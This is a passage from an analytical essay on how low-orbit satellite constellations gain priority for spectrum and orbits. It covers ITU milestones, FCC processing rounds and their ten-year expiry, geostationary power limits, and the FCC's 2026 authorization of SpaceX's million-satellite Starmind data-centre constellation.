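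Neither filing was reduced, because Resolution 35 has a transitional clause for early systems. It allowed a government with firm contracts for satellites and launches to avoid the first reduction. The ITU's table lists the milestone as not met for both filings, but under the clause each remains at 288 satellites, with one in orbit. Without it, Liechtenstein would have kept 20 of the 576 satellites in its filings.

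The second milestone for 3ECOM-1 required 144 satellites by 10 June 2026. A document list from ITU (2026) shows that the Board received a request from Liechtenstein that month to extend this deadline too. If the filing still had only one satellite and received no relief, the formula would limit it to two.

Rivada had a fair argument. It inherited a deadline that its predecessor had done little to meet, and a company that has signed contracts for hundreds of satellites is not a speculator in the way Tongasat was. But any extension disadvantages the operators who filed next, who have been designing around 576 satellites for years. The Board is likely to see more of these cases. In March 2026 it had a request from Canada to further extend the first milestone for MULTUS, an 80-satellite system that had one satellite in orbit at the time of the 2025 table.

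### Whether milestones deter speculation

There is little evidence so far that the milestones deter speculative filings, although in theory a company gains little from a claim it will lose, and investors who know the deadlines will not pay much for one. Falle and colleagues found that over 900,000 of the satellites in their count had been filed since the members adopted the milestones, and concluded that the milestones had not been particularly effective against speculative filings.

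That comparison cannot show what would have happened without the milestones. Launch costs were falling and Starlink had shown that a huge constellation could work, so filings would probably have risen under any rule. Rwanda's filing alone makes up more than a third of the 900,000. No constellation filed after 2019 will reach its first milestone before late 2028, so applicants have not yet seen anyone in their position lose anything for missing one.

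The formula itself is a stronger reason for doubt, because the surviving claim is the smallest of *F*, 10*a*, 2*b* and *c*, so raising *F* can never reduce it. Filing for too few satellites permanently caps the claim, since any extra ones need a new filing with a later date. A company that expects to launch 5,000 satellites but might one day want 30,000 is therefore better off filing for 30,000. Processing fees and the limits that protect geostationary satellites discourage large filings, but the fees are modest and splitting a constellation avoids some of the limits.

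A company that has launched only one satellite can keep its filing at full size for about nine years. To keep it for twelve, the company needs a tenth of its constellation in orbit, and to keep it for fourteen it needs half. Hill notes that a company could launch its first satellite at the end of the seventh year and take another seven to finish, which "could result in 14 years where spectrum is warehoused". This overstates what an idle claimant can do, since a company with half its constellation in orbit is hardly warehousing spectrum. But even nine years is longer than most low-orbit satellites last.

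The milestones are therefore better at shrinking claims than at discouraging them. Setting the first one earlier would help latecomers most. If operators had to deploy 1 or 2 percent of a filing's satellites by the seven-year limit, CTC-1 would need 967 or 1,934 satellites in orbit by the end of 2032, and a claim backed by one demonstration satellite would collapse two years sooner. Falle and colleagues suggest other remedies, including limits on constellation size, higher fees for large filings, and bonds that operators would get back after removing their satellites from orbit.

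### No reserved share in low orbit

The a priori plans reserve a geostationary position for a country with no satellites, even if that position is degraded, but in low orbit the country can only file after everyone else.

The geostationary plans would be difficult to copy for low orbit. A geostationary position over Malawi is useful to Malawi all day. A satellite 550 km up circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, and a dish that needs it at least 25 degrees above the horizon can use it only while it is over a point within about 8.5 degrees of arc of the dish. A circle of that radius covers 0.54 percent of the Earth's surface, so on average only one satellite in 184 is usable from a given town. A national constellation for Malawi would need well over a hundred satellites, and more than 99 percent of its capacity would be over other parts of the world.

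A reserved share in low orbit could therefore be a slice of spectrum that early constellations must leave free, or an amount of interference they must tolerate from later ones, but not an orbital position. Regional groups would benefit most, since neighbours could share one constellation. African countries have begun to work as a group in the geostationary bands. The special procedure for countries with nothing on the fixed-service List had attracted no requests by March 2025, but a year later the Bureau reported eight submissions from Angola on behalf of the Southern African Development Community.

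The first operators to arrive are also filling the physical space in low orbit, over which the ITU has no authority. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Starlink had over 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites in low orbit in July 2026, and argues that early occupation creates advantages that are hard to reverse. It calls for binding caps on satellite density and an international power to reclaim orbits from speculative or profit-driven projects. A cap alone could make matters worse for latecomers. If governments set it near the present number, the satellites already in orbit would use up most of the allowance, and SpaceX would hold about two-thirds of it.

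### The developing countries' proposals

In 2022 the ITU's plenipotentiary conference, which sets the organization's direction, called for urgent studies of non-geostationary orbits, including equitable access to them. Some members wanted the next radio conference to go further. *Studies to develop regulatory provisions and technical methods* (2023), a draft from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), would have put "fair, equitable access" to these orbits on a conference agenda. Another draft among the APT papers said that the Radio Regulations lacked an appropriate framework for managing large constellations.

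Members agreed on a narrower agenda for the next conference, which meets in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. At the request of the African Telecommunications Union, it includes an item on equitable access to about 10 GHz of spectrum in four bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz. These bands will be important for future broadband satellites. The item does not cover the lower bands, where the big constellations already operate.

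A June 2026 brief by Uganda's communications regulator, UCC (2026), sets out four options. Method A would change nothing, on the grounds that existing procedures give adequate access. Method B would favour countries that have no geostationary network on the Master Register in these bands and no more than one overlapping filing in coordination. It might also give them eight years instead of seven to launch, but it would not help low-orbit systems. Method C would write separate rules for geostationary and low-orbit systems. Method D would give preference to qualifying geostationary and low-orbit filings. It would also let the Bureau help developing countries and attend their coordination talks, allow some flexibility on the seven-year limit, and include consideration of further measures against hoarding.

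Method D offers latecomers in low orbit the most, but it would not apply retroactively to any existing network or filing. If CTC-1 uses these bands, it would keep priority over any African constellation. The preference would apply only against filings that other countries make after the rule takes effect. Each filing made before then would reduce its value, and the prospect of the rule gives countries a reason to file early. The African countries may have had little choice but to protect existing filings, because when Colombia proposed priority for newcomers in 2002, the main objection was operators' fear for their existing plans.

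Eligibility will also be difficult. A company that already files through several governments could look for one that qualifies, and a preference meant for Uganda or Malawi would then serve a constellation based in California. A similar problem arises with fees, which the ITU waives for some filings. At the ITU's 2026 council, according to the ITU, one member complained that developing countries often used their free filings to help developed ones. The member suggested limiting the waiver to purposes such as regional satellite projects, a condition that would also suit Method D.

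The ITU's plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026 was another opportunity. By March the African group had submitted two common proposals, both for leaving the ITU's Constitution and Convention unchanged (African Telecommunication Union's *Proposals for the work of the conference* (2026)). This did not preclude reforming the rules that decide who gets access, because only a radio conference can change them. The European Union supported equitable access for all governments and noted the growth of large constellations, but its practical demand was that everyone comply with the existing Regulations (Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026)).

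Governments from 179 countries attended. According to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026), they agreed to expand the ITU's work on space communications and adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. Jewett's *ITU Calls for Spectrum Work to Support Lunar Missions* (2026) reports that the resolution strengthens the ITU's role in radio communications around the Moon. The decision on low orbit is still up to the Shanghai conference.

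### Landing rights

Developing countries have more power over access to their customers than over the queue for orbits and frequencies. A dish that sends signals to a satellite is a radio station, and under the Radio Regulations it needs a licence from the government of the territory where it stands. The industry calls a government's permission to serve its territory "landing rights". No one disputes Colombia's authority over dishes on its own soil, though it could not make satellite owners seek its permission to station satellites above it.

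A government can attach conditions to this permission, such as local ground stations, lower prices for schools or a share for a domestic company. In 2021 India ordered SpaceX to stop pre-selling Starlink without a licence, and it granted one only in 2025, with security requirements. A group of countries could in principle seek a more lasting concession by opening their markets only to constellations whose sponsoring governments agreed to make room for the group's own filings.

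How much a country could extract from an operator depends on its market. A constellation's satellites pass over every country in their path whether or not anyone there pays, so serving one more costs little, and an operator that refuses loses only the revenue from that country. India's market is worth waiting for, but Malawi has far less to offer on its own, and its people go without the service while it holds out.

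A refusal can be hard to enforce, as Iran has found. It complained to the ITU that Starlink terminals were operating on its territory without permission. The Board agreed that this broke the rules and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for the network, to stop it. The case was still on the Board's agenda in March 2026. Many Iranians use the terminals to get round their government's censorship, so the right to refuse service, which gives poor countries some bargaining power, also helps governments cut their people off from uncensored internet access.

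The Shanghai conference will consider how to act against unauthorized terminals and which territories a constellation's service area may include. RCC's *Proposals to the preliminary draft of the Common Proposals* (2025), from the regional communications body of Russia and its neighbours, sought an ITU resolution on low-orbit systems covering non-discriminatory access, security and national sovereignty. Stronger rules of this kind would make a country's refusal of service easier to enforce, but they would not give any country higher priority for frequencies.

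## The US system of equal sharing within a filing round

The ITU ranks low-orbit constellations by the day their governments filed. The US regulator, the FCC, instead groups applications from companies that want to serve American customers into processing rounds. Everyone in a round has equal rights to the spectrum, whatever day they applied. Since 2023, an earlier round's priority over the next has also had an end date.

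### How a round works

The FCC adopted rounds because a strict queue could have let one low-orbit constellation shut all others out of a band. (It still licenses geostationary satellites first come, first served.) Until 2026, when a company was the first to apply for a band, the FCC issued a public notice giving others a limited time, recently 90 days, to apply for the same frequencies. It then licensed everyone who qualified. Foreign operators could join by requesting access to the US market. OneWeb and Canada's Telesat entered the first round for the Ku- and Ka-bands, between 10.7 and 30 GHz, in 2016–17, alongside SpaceX's first-generation Starlink.

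Companies in the same round must first try to agree on how to avoid interference. If they fail, a default rule applies only when their satellites line up closely enough for interference to raise the noise at a receiver by 6 percent. Interference at that level is 10 log₁₀ 0.06, or −12.2 decibels, relative to the noise already there. Each of the *n* systems involved must then keep to 1/*n* of the band until the alignment ends. Two constellations sharing 2,000 MHz would each have 1,000 MHz during these alignments and the full 2,000 MHz the rest of the time.

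Each company gets an equal share however many satellites it has, which helps a small newcomer. SpaceX has pointed out that a system of 200 satellites gets as much spectrum as one of 10,000. Being early still brings a small advantage, because the first company with a working satellite is the first to choose its part of the band.

Alignments would be very common if operators did nothing to avoid them. Roberts (2026) calculates in *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* that a typical dish needs at least 8.1 degrees between its own satellite and a single interfering one to stay below the trigger. With twenty interfering satellites, it needs 27 degrees. Both sides therefore risk losing half the band much of the time, which gives them a strong reason to negotiate. SpaceX and OneWeb reached an agreement in 2022.

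### What a later round owes an earlier one

A constellation from a later round must protect those already operating from earlier rounds. Before it starts service, it has to certify that it has an agreement with each of them or show by simulation that it will do little harm. In 2024 the FCC set two limits for the simulation. The newcomer may reduce the data rate of an earlier system's link by no more than 3 percent on average:

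1 − ∫*R*(SINR) d*t* / ∫*R*(SNR) d*t* ≤ 0.03

*R* is the data rate that a given signal quality allows, SNR is the signal's strength relative to noise alone, and SINR is its strength relative to noise plus the newcomer's interference. The newcomer may also make the link unusable for at most an extra 0.4 percent of the time, about 35 hours a year.

These limits apply to each newcomer separately. The FCC declined to cap their combined interference, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Revises Satellite System Spectrum Sharing Rules*. Two newcomers together could therefore reduce an earlier system's data rate by about 6 percent, which Roberts calls a "cumulative loophole".

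An American licence holder would find it harder to hold up a rival with a satellite that does not exist, as country A did to country B in the earlier example. The FCC's *Revising Spectrum Sharing Rules for Non-Geostationary Orbit, Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2023) requires a newcomer to protect only systems that are operating. If an earlier licensee launches later, the newcomer has 60 days to certify an agreement or submit a simulation. It can operate while the FCC reviews the simulation, provided it causes no harmful interference and accepts any it receives. The FCC allows this to remove established operators' incentive to delay rivals by opposing every simulation. An operator that refuses to negotiate in good faith can be fined or lose its licence.

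How much a newcomer gives up to protect an earlier system depends largely on how many satellites the newcomer can choose from. Kim, Roberts and Andrews (2023), in *Feasibility Analysis of In-Band Coexistence in Dense LEO Satellite Communication Systems*, simulated Amazon's Kuiper constellation, now called Amazon Leo, sharing frequencies near 20 GHz with Starlink. Kuiper's 3,236 satellites had to protect customers served by Starlink's 4,408. The simulation covered 24 hours in 30-second steps and placed one customer of each company at the same spot, the worst case for interference.

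At almost any moment, some pairs of satellites would have interfered badly and others hardly at all. Kuiper could usually protect the Starlink customer by serving its own from a different satellite, often losing only a fraction of a decibel of signal quality. But to do this, it had to know which Starlink satellite was serving the customer, and operators don't share that information. When Kuiper knew only roughly where the satellite was, it still had ten suitable satellites on average, but the loss rose to as much as 2 dB on average and about 4 dB in the worst case. A link that starts at 10 dB loses 17 percent of its capacity if its signal quality drops by 2 dB and 33 percent if it drops by 4 dB, according to the standard capacity formula, log₂(1 + SINR).

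An established operator's secrecy can therefore burden a newcomer more than the duty to protect that operator does. The FCC considered requiring operators to disclose which satellites they are using, but decided only to consider a refusal to disclose when judging whether an operator has acted in good faith.

Roberts cites a later study in which choosing satellites carefully met the regulatory limits and preserved over 95 percent of link capacity. These results probably overstate how well a real newcomer would do. Kim and colleagues modelled one satellite and one beam from each company, and gave Kuiper its full constellation. With a tenth of its satellites in orbit, Kuiper would have had about one suitable satellite on average instead of ten, and at times none. A third or fourth constellation would leave it even fewer clear directions. Protection therefore constrains a newcomer most when it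 is just starting out and has few satellites to choose from.

### Protection that expires after ten years

In April 2023 the FCC put a time limit on this protection. Ten years after the FCC grants the first licence or market access in a round, the systems in that round "will no longer be required to protect" those from earlier rounds (Federal Register, 2025). Systems from the two rounds then share the band as equals, and must split it during alignments if they have no agreement.

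The clock starts with the newcomers' round and not with the established operator's licence. An early constellation therefore loses its priority over each later round on a different date. In the Ku- and Ka-bands, the dates look like this:

| Round | First grant | Must protect earlier rounds until |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2020 (Amazon) | 2030 |
| Third | January 2026, if early grants under waivers count | January 2036 |
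| 2027 (example) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2038 |

No newcomer has to wait more than ten years for equal status, but an early operator always has priority over the most recent arrivals. Starlink satellites last only five to seven years, so a newcomer with similar satellites will probably have to replace its first ones before it gains that status.

Amazon, which had no system in the first round, argued that an earlier system's priority should expire six years after that system was licensed. SpaceX, which had systems in both rounds, also supported an expiry date. Both said expiry would encourage new entry and limit incumbents' advantages. OneWeb, Telesat, SES and several other established operators opposed any expiry. They argued that it would put existing customers' service at risk and discourage investment, and that newcomers would stall negotiations until the priority ran out.

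The FCC doubted that anyone would run a nearly complete constellation for years without an agreement just to wait for a better position. It also noted that low-orbit operators replace their satellites often and that many were already applying in later rounds for second-generation systems, which would benefit from expiry. The second point is a good answer to SpaceX but a weaker one to a company that can afford only one generation of satellites.

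The investment objection seems weaker than it sounds, because a steady benefit lasting ten years has most of the value of a permanent one. It is worth 61 percent as much to an investor who discounts future income at 10 percent a year, and 75 percent as much at a discount rate of 15 percent. An early operator gets more than this, because the ten years begin only when the regulator issues the first grant in a rival's round.

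Intelsat argued that the rule gave nobody a reason to deploy quickly, and wanted the ten-year period to start with the earlier round. The FCC replied that an early operator would then, after a fixed date, have to share equally with every new round immediately, before it could see which newcomers would actually launch. The FCC chose ten years partly because newcomers have nine years to finish deploying. That timing is convenient for engineers, but a newcomer needs good access to spectrum while it is trying to win its first customers, and it may have failed by year ten.

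The FCC applied the rule to existing licences as well as new ones. It had issued the existing licences subject to rule changes and had never promised protection from all later systems. It also reasoned that exempting the first round would deny newcomers the rule's benefit for as long as those constellations operated. By contrast, the preference for developing countries that ITU members will consider at Shanghai in 2027 would not affect existing filings. The FCC could act more easily because it issues the licences, whereas the ITU's rules need the consent of governments that hold early filings.

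Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, said that first movers would not be able to "hold on to that regulatory privilege forever", but no priority has expired yet. In 2023 the FCC was still asking what equality should mean between an established operator and a new one.

### The third rounds and the waivers

Rounds opened irregularly, so a company that missed one could wait years for the next. The second Ku- and Ka-band round opened in 2020 and the third on 5 June 2026, with a deadline of 6 July, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* (2026). A third V-band round (37.5 to 51.4 GHz) opened the same day.

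By then the FCC had already waived the round rules, in January and February 2026, for another 7,500 Starlink satellites, 4,504 Amazon Leo satellites and 4,178 from a newer company, Logos Space Services. As a condition of the waivers, the three companies had to join the next round for the frequencies concerned.

The waivers let these companies start building and launching about five months before the round opened, and whoever launches first gets first choice when the band is split. The waivers did not give them a higher rank, since anyone who applied by 6 July has equal rights. Other applicants had only a month to file, a third of the time recent rounds had allowed.

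The early grants may also have helped those other applicants. Under the 2023 order, a partial grant can start the ten-year clock if the FCC counts it as part of the later round. If SpaceX's grant of 9 January started the clock, a company that receives its licence in 2027 will have to protect earlier rounds for only about nine years.

### The licensing rules of July 2026

The FCC had regularly waived its round rules, and in July 2026 it replaced them. Under the FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), a round opens every 1 January and closes on 31 October, whether or not anyone applies. The first round, in 2027, will cover the Ku-, Ka-, Q- and V-bands. The order keeps the splitting rule and the ten-year expiry. The FCC asked for comments on whether the ten years should always begin on the 1 January after the round, which would make the dates easier to track.

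Joining a round is now optional. *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the choice as priority in exchange for heavier obligations. A company that joins must post a $10 million bond within 30 days of receiving its licence. The bond shrinks as the company launches satellites and reaches zero when it has launched 90 percent of the constellation. The company must have half its satellites in orbit within six years and all within nine. A company that stays out posts no bond and follows the ITU's looser milestones, but it must operate compatibly with existing and future systems.

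The bond resembles the deposit that ITU members debated in the 1990s and did not adopt. It is the same for constellations of any size, so it works out to $100,000 per satellite for a system of 100 and $1,000 for a system of 10,000. It should discourage companies without funding, but it gives a large operator little reason to ask for fewer satellites.

The FCC moves a company that misses its six-year milestone to a later filing round. For example, a company that applies in 2027, receives its licence in 2028 and has fewer than half its satellites in orbit by 2034 will move to the 2034 round, behind everyone who applied in the years between and met their own milestones. Its constellation keeps its full size, whereas the ITU's Resolution 35 shrinks a late constellation but can let it keep its original priority date. The FCC's penalty helps the companies that applied later more, because they no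 longer have to design around a system that is running late.

Annual rounds spare newcomers a long wait but make the system more like a queue. A company that applies in 2028 will rank behind every company in the 2027 round, whereas less frequent rounds might have put them all on equal terms. Because each year adds a new rank, newcomers will depend more on the ten-year expiry than they did when the FCC adopted it.

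### Power limits that protect geostationary satellites

Processing rounds settle priority only among low-orbit constellations. In most of the bands they use, these constellations must all protect geostationary satellites, even those that arrive later, and this obligation does not expire.

The main protection is a set of limits on equivalent power flux density (EPFD), a measure of the power that a whole constellation delivers to a dish aimed at a geostationary satellite. It adds up the contributions of all the satellites:

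EPFD = Σ (*P*ᵢ / 4π*d*ᵢ²) × *g*ᵢ

*P*ᵢ is the effective power that satellite *i* sends toward the dish, *d*ᵢ is its distance from the dish, and *g*ᵢ is the dish's sensitivity in that direction as a fraction of its maximum. A satellite crossing the dish's line of sight counts in full, and one far off to the side counts very little. An operator can stay within the limits by switching off beams near that line, lowering its power or using fewer satellites to serve the same place.

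ITU members adopted the limits in 2000, basing them on constellation designs from the late 1990s. SpaceX and Amazon have the most to gain from loosening them. The FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) found that the limits effectively allowed an operator only one satellite for a given area and frequency, although eight could serve it without harming geostationary networks.

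On 30 April 2026 the FCC replaced the limits within the United States. Low-orbit and geostationary operators must now negotiate, and if they cannot agree, the low-orbit constellation must stay within fixed interference limits. It may reduce a geostationary link's average data rate by at most 3 percent and make the link unusable for at most an extra 0.1 percent of the time, about nine hours a year. Links that cannot adapt their data rate to interference have a separate limit. Low-orbit satellites must also keep at least 3 degrees away from the geostationary orbit, as seen from the dish. As with later rounds, the FCC set no limit on the combined effect of several constellations.

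The FCC expects benefits of well over $2 billion and cites estimates by SpaceX and Amazon that the same satellites could carry 100 to 700 percent more traffic. An operator would reach the upper figure by using eight satellites where it used one. The FCC also cites a study in which 74 to 180 percent more capacity cuts the average cost per unit by 43 to 64 percent. That reduction comes from dividing the same cost by more capacity, so prices may not fall unless operators can sell the extra capacity and face enough competition to pass on the saving. A newcomer could also benefit, since it would need fewer satellites to offer the same service, but SpaceX can use the new rules immediately with the thousands of satellites it already has in orbit.

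Geostationary operators gain from keeping the old limits, which protect their customers from interference and limit a competitor's capacity. Looser limits could bring developing countries faster low-orbit service, but could also add interference to the geostationary shares reserved for them. Malawi's upper-band allotment, already badly degraded on paper, receives signals between 10.7 and 11.45 GHz, where the international limits apply.

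The United States has had less success changing the limits worldwide. In 2023 it and nine other countries in the Americas proposed that the 2027 radio conference in Shanghai review them. ITU members rejected the agenda item and agreed only to technical studies, whose results will go to the conference "without any regulatory consequences". The studies could still strengthen the American case, but unless members change their minds, the United States can probably win no more in Shanghai than a place on a later conference's agenda.

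### Equal over the United States, ranked by date abroad

The FCC's sharing rules apply to a constellation with a US licence anywhere in the world, but to one with a foreign licence only when it serves the United States. Elsewhere, ITU filing dates determine priority between a US-licensed constellation and a foreign-licensed one, and Roberts notes that the ITU has no default split or expiry comparable to the American ones. First-generation Starlink and OneWeb have equal status over Kansas because both joined the first round. Over Kenya, the one with the earlier ITU filing for the frequencies in question has priority, unless the companies have agreed otherwise. Operators may therefore have to change how a satellite transmits when it crosses a border.

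The power limits also depend on the country being served. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026), which SpaceX received as a licence in January, requires Starlink to meet the EPFD limits outside the United States except where another country has authorized different ones for service on its own territory. A government that wants more low-orbit capacity can therefore loosen the limits at home without waiting for an ITU conference.

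The African constellation imagined earlier, which files in June 2027, could join that year's US round if it met the FCC's conditions. Over the United States, it would have equal standing with every other system in the round, and by about 2038 with systems from earlier rounds too. Over Africa, where its customers are, it would still rank behind China's CTC-1 filing in any frequencies they share, and that priority would have no expiry date.

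The United States also competes in the ITU's queue. In the July 2026 order, the FCC agreed to send filings to the ITU for companies that have not yet applied for a US licence, because other governments already do this. Although a company must now post a $10 million bond for priority in the US, the order makes it easier to claim priority at the ITU without one.

Other governments could copy the American rules by making equal sharing and a ten-year expiry conditions of landing rights. Operators would probably accept this from a large market such as India or a group of African countries acting together. The rules would apply only to service in the territory of the governments that adopted them, so a newcomer would need many governments to do so to escape the ITU's order of priority along the whole path of its satellites.

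## The authorization of one million data-centre satellites

On 25 November 2026 the FCC authorized SpaceX to put Starmind, a constellation of up to one million AI data-centre satellites, into low orbit. At full size, Starmind would have about five times as many satellites as China's two CTC filings combined, and roughly as many as all the large constellations that governments filed with the ITU from 2017 to 2022. It would hardly use radio, so the orbits it would fill matter more than its place in a frequency queue.

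### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for review five days later. The company argued that power, land and cooling on the ground were becoming too scarce to meet AI's demand for computing, while satellites could use sunlight and radiate their heat into space. It called the project a first step towards "a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all the energy of its star.

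The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites that would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up, some in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator and others in sun-synchronous orbits, which keep a nearly constant angle to the Sun. Lasers would link them to one another and to Starlink satellites, which would carry the data to and from the ground. SpaceX also asked to use 18.3–19.3 GHz for radio downlinks and 28.6–29.1 GHz for uplinks. It offered to cause no harmful interference and to accept any interference it received.

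SpaceX also asked for four waivers. Three would have excused it from joining a processing round, meeting deployment milestones and posting a surety bond. The fourth concerned technical details on a form, such as channel plans. With all four, SpaceX would have had permission for a million satellites, with no deadline for launching any of them and no money at risk.

### The objections

Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX's plan was speculative and would also harm competition. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) calls these arguments contradictory. They are compatible, because a planned satellite that never launches can still delay a real one, as the ITU learned in the 1990s. SpaceX's better point was that Amazon was behind on its own constellation. It quoted a post that the FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, made on 11 March, while the agency was still considering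 SpaceX's application. Carr wrote that Amazon would miss its next milestone by about 1,000 satellites and should spend its time on that instead of on petitions.

Amazon also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would block other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting anyone's launch times, and that it publishes their predicted positions about once an hour.

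Viasat, which operates geostationary satellites, objected on the grounds of interference and congestion. SpaceX answered that lasers cause no radio interference and that it would use radio only as a backup. It then accused Viasat of using low-orbit frequencies without permission for seven years and asked the FCC to cancel Viasat's licences.

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, made a narrower request. It accepted that several operators could share low orbit, but wanted the licence to state that it gave SpaceX no right to particular orbital shells, the narrow bands of altitude in which constellations fly. SpaceX called this a truism and objected to having it written only into its own licence. It added that it had "never claimed exclusive access over specific orbital shells or priority over future systems". Later applicants can quote that statement, but it does not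 oblige SpaceX to move any satellite out of their way.

Astronomers feared that the satellites would leave bright trails across their images. SpaceX said it would aim for a brightness of magnitude 7, which is slightly too faint to see with the naked eye under a dark sky but still bright for a large telescope. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted regulators to assess all the data-centre proposals together, including the effects of more launches and of many satellites burning up in the atmosphere.

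### What the FCC granted and deferred

The FCC's Space Bureau denied the petitions of Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. It allowed six groups of orbits at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, with the upper limit about half the maximum SpaceX had requested. It also halved the downlink band, to 18.8–19.3 GHz. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the order's heading describes the application as granted in part and deferred in part.

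Canales (2026), an industry analyst who used to work for Viasat, reports in *Starmind* that the Bureau accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km, whereas SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that. The Bureau also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. So SpaceX presumably needs a further decision before it can fill most of the shells on its licence.

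SpaceX got most of what it had sought through the waivers, largely because the FCC's July rules had made both the processing round and its bond optional. If SpaceX had joined a round, the standard $10 million bond would have come to $10 per satellite. SpaceX must still meet milestones, but on the ITU's long timetable instead of the FCC's stricter one. It must have one satellite in operation by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040.

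This pace is far beyond anything the industry has done. Going from 500,000 satellites to a million between 2038 and 2040 would mean adding 250,000 a year, more than twenty times the number of Starlink satellites now in orbit. If Starmind's satellites last five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year to maintain a million, and nearly 550 old ones would come down every day.

Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch the full million. If the FCC follows the ITU's formula, a shortfall will reduce the authorization but not end it. SpaceX must report every January and July how many satellites it has launched and retired, so outsiders can see how much of the claim is in use.

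According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the licence lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, the licence would end in 2042, only two years after the deadline for the full constellation. It would end in 2048 if SpaceX waits until November 2033. SpaceX could then apply for a replacement system.

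### What the FCC would not consider

Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The FCC also declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. Two months earlier, it had exempted space activities from certain federal environmental rules, according to Jewett’s (2026) *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*.

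SpaceX had argued that US environmental law does not reach activities in space, and that other agencies already examine launches. Neither argument covers satellites burning up on re-entry, which happens in the Earth's atmosphere and is not part of a launch. SpaceX has promised to study the effects with federal agencies and to deploy in phases so that it can adjust, but the authorization does not seem to include any condition that depends on the results.

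The American Astronomical Society replied that if the FCC will not consider the night sky, no other licensing agency can. The FCC's position is a little awkward, because it has regulated orbital debris since 2004 and debris is not a radio matter either. Congress could give the job to another agency, but until it does, a company in the United States can get permission for a million satellites without anyone deciding whether their effects on the night sky or the upper atmosphere are acceptable.

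### Little priority in radio

Being early gives Starmind almost no rights to frequencies. SpaceX may use its two bands only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. It must coordinate with existing and future operators of communications satellites in those bands, cannot claim protection from their interference, and must immediately suspend any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. A company that arrives in 2035 with an ordinary licence for the same band would therefore rank ahead of Starmind, even though Starmind came first.

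SpaceX can accept such weak terms because Starmind's traffic will reach the ground through Starlink, which already has far stronger rights in its own bands. A rival without a communications constellation must obtain its own frequencies or pay to use someone else's, and SpaceX will be one of the sellers.

### Why lasers need no place in the queue

The Radio Regulations define radio waves as those below 3,000 GHz. A typical communications laser has a wavelength of 1.55 millionths of a metre, or a frequency of about 193,000 GHz, more than sixty times that limit. Governments therefore do not have to file laser links with the ITU, coordinate them with anyone or enter them in the Master Register.

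This is reasonable because laser beams are so narrow. A laser with a 10 cm telescope has a beam about 0.001 degrees wide, by the same rule of thumb that gives a household television dish a beam 3 degrees wide. After 1,000 km, the laser beam is some 19 m across, while the dish's would be 52 km across. Two laser links almost never hit the same receiver, so operators don't need to ration their use.

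ITU members agreed in 2002 that radio conferences could regulate higher frequencies. A conference considered laser links in 2012 and saw no need for rules. That decision was about interference, but the ITU's limits on how long a claim can last all apply to frequencies. A satellite that used no radio would therefore have no filing and face no seven-year limit or milestones. It might also fall outside the treaty promise of equitable access, which covers radio frequencies and "associated orbits".

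SpaceX wants a radio backup for Starmind because clouds block lasers and an operator needs some way to reach a satellite whose laser has failed. This backup is why the FCC could set deadlines and conditions. If laser control became reliable enough, SpaceX or a competitor could drop the radio and avoid this kind of oversight, though the US government would still have to license the launches and supervise the satellites under the Outer Space Treaty.

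### The orbits with the most sunlight

No authority assigns physical positions in low orbit. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before activities that might cause harmful interference. It sets no limit on the number of satellites and no rule for who should move to avoid a collision.

For a solar-powered data centre, the best orbits run along the line between day and night. Satellites there cross the equator at about dawn and dusk, and almost always have the Sun in view. To stay on that line all year, the plane of the orbit must turn by about one degree a day, which the Earth's equatorial bulge will do for free if the tilt is right:

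cos *i* = −(*a* / 12,352)³·⁵

Here *i* is the tilt of the orbit to the equator and *a* is its distance from the Earth's centre in kilometres. The tilt is about 98.2 degrees at an altitude of 700 km and 99.5 degrees at 1,000 km. Each altitude therefore has one suitable tilt, and at that tilt only two rings lie on the day–night line. Satellites in one ring head north over the dawn side, and those in the other head north over the dusk side. A few more rings slightly off the line would do nearly as well. Because there are so few suitable rings, the resource is more like the geostationary orbit, which is also a ring, than like the rest of low orbit.

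Satellites orbiting in opposite directions at the same altitude would meet almost head-on above the equator, at nearly 15 km a second. Operators would therefore need to agree on a direction for each altitude, and the first operator to launch large numbers of satellites there will in effect choose it.

A latecomer that cannot get into these rings can still use other orbits. A satellite 700 km up in an orbit tilted 30 degrees spends up to 36 percent of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. To average the same power as one in constant sunlight, it would need up to 56 percent more solar panel, plus batteries. This is a real handicap, but SpaceX itself plans to put half of Starmind in such orbits. The approved rings below about 1,400 km also pass through the Earth's shadow during part of the year.

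### How one constellation crowds another

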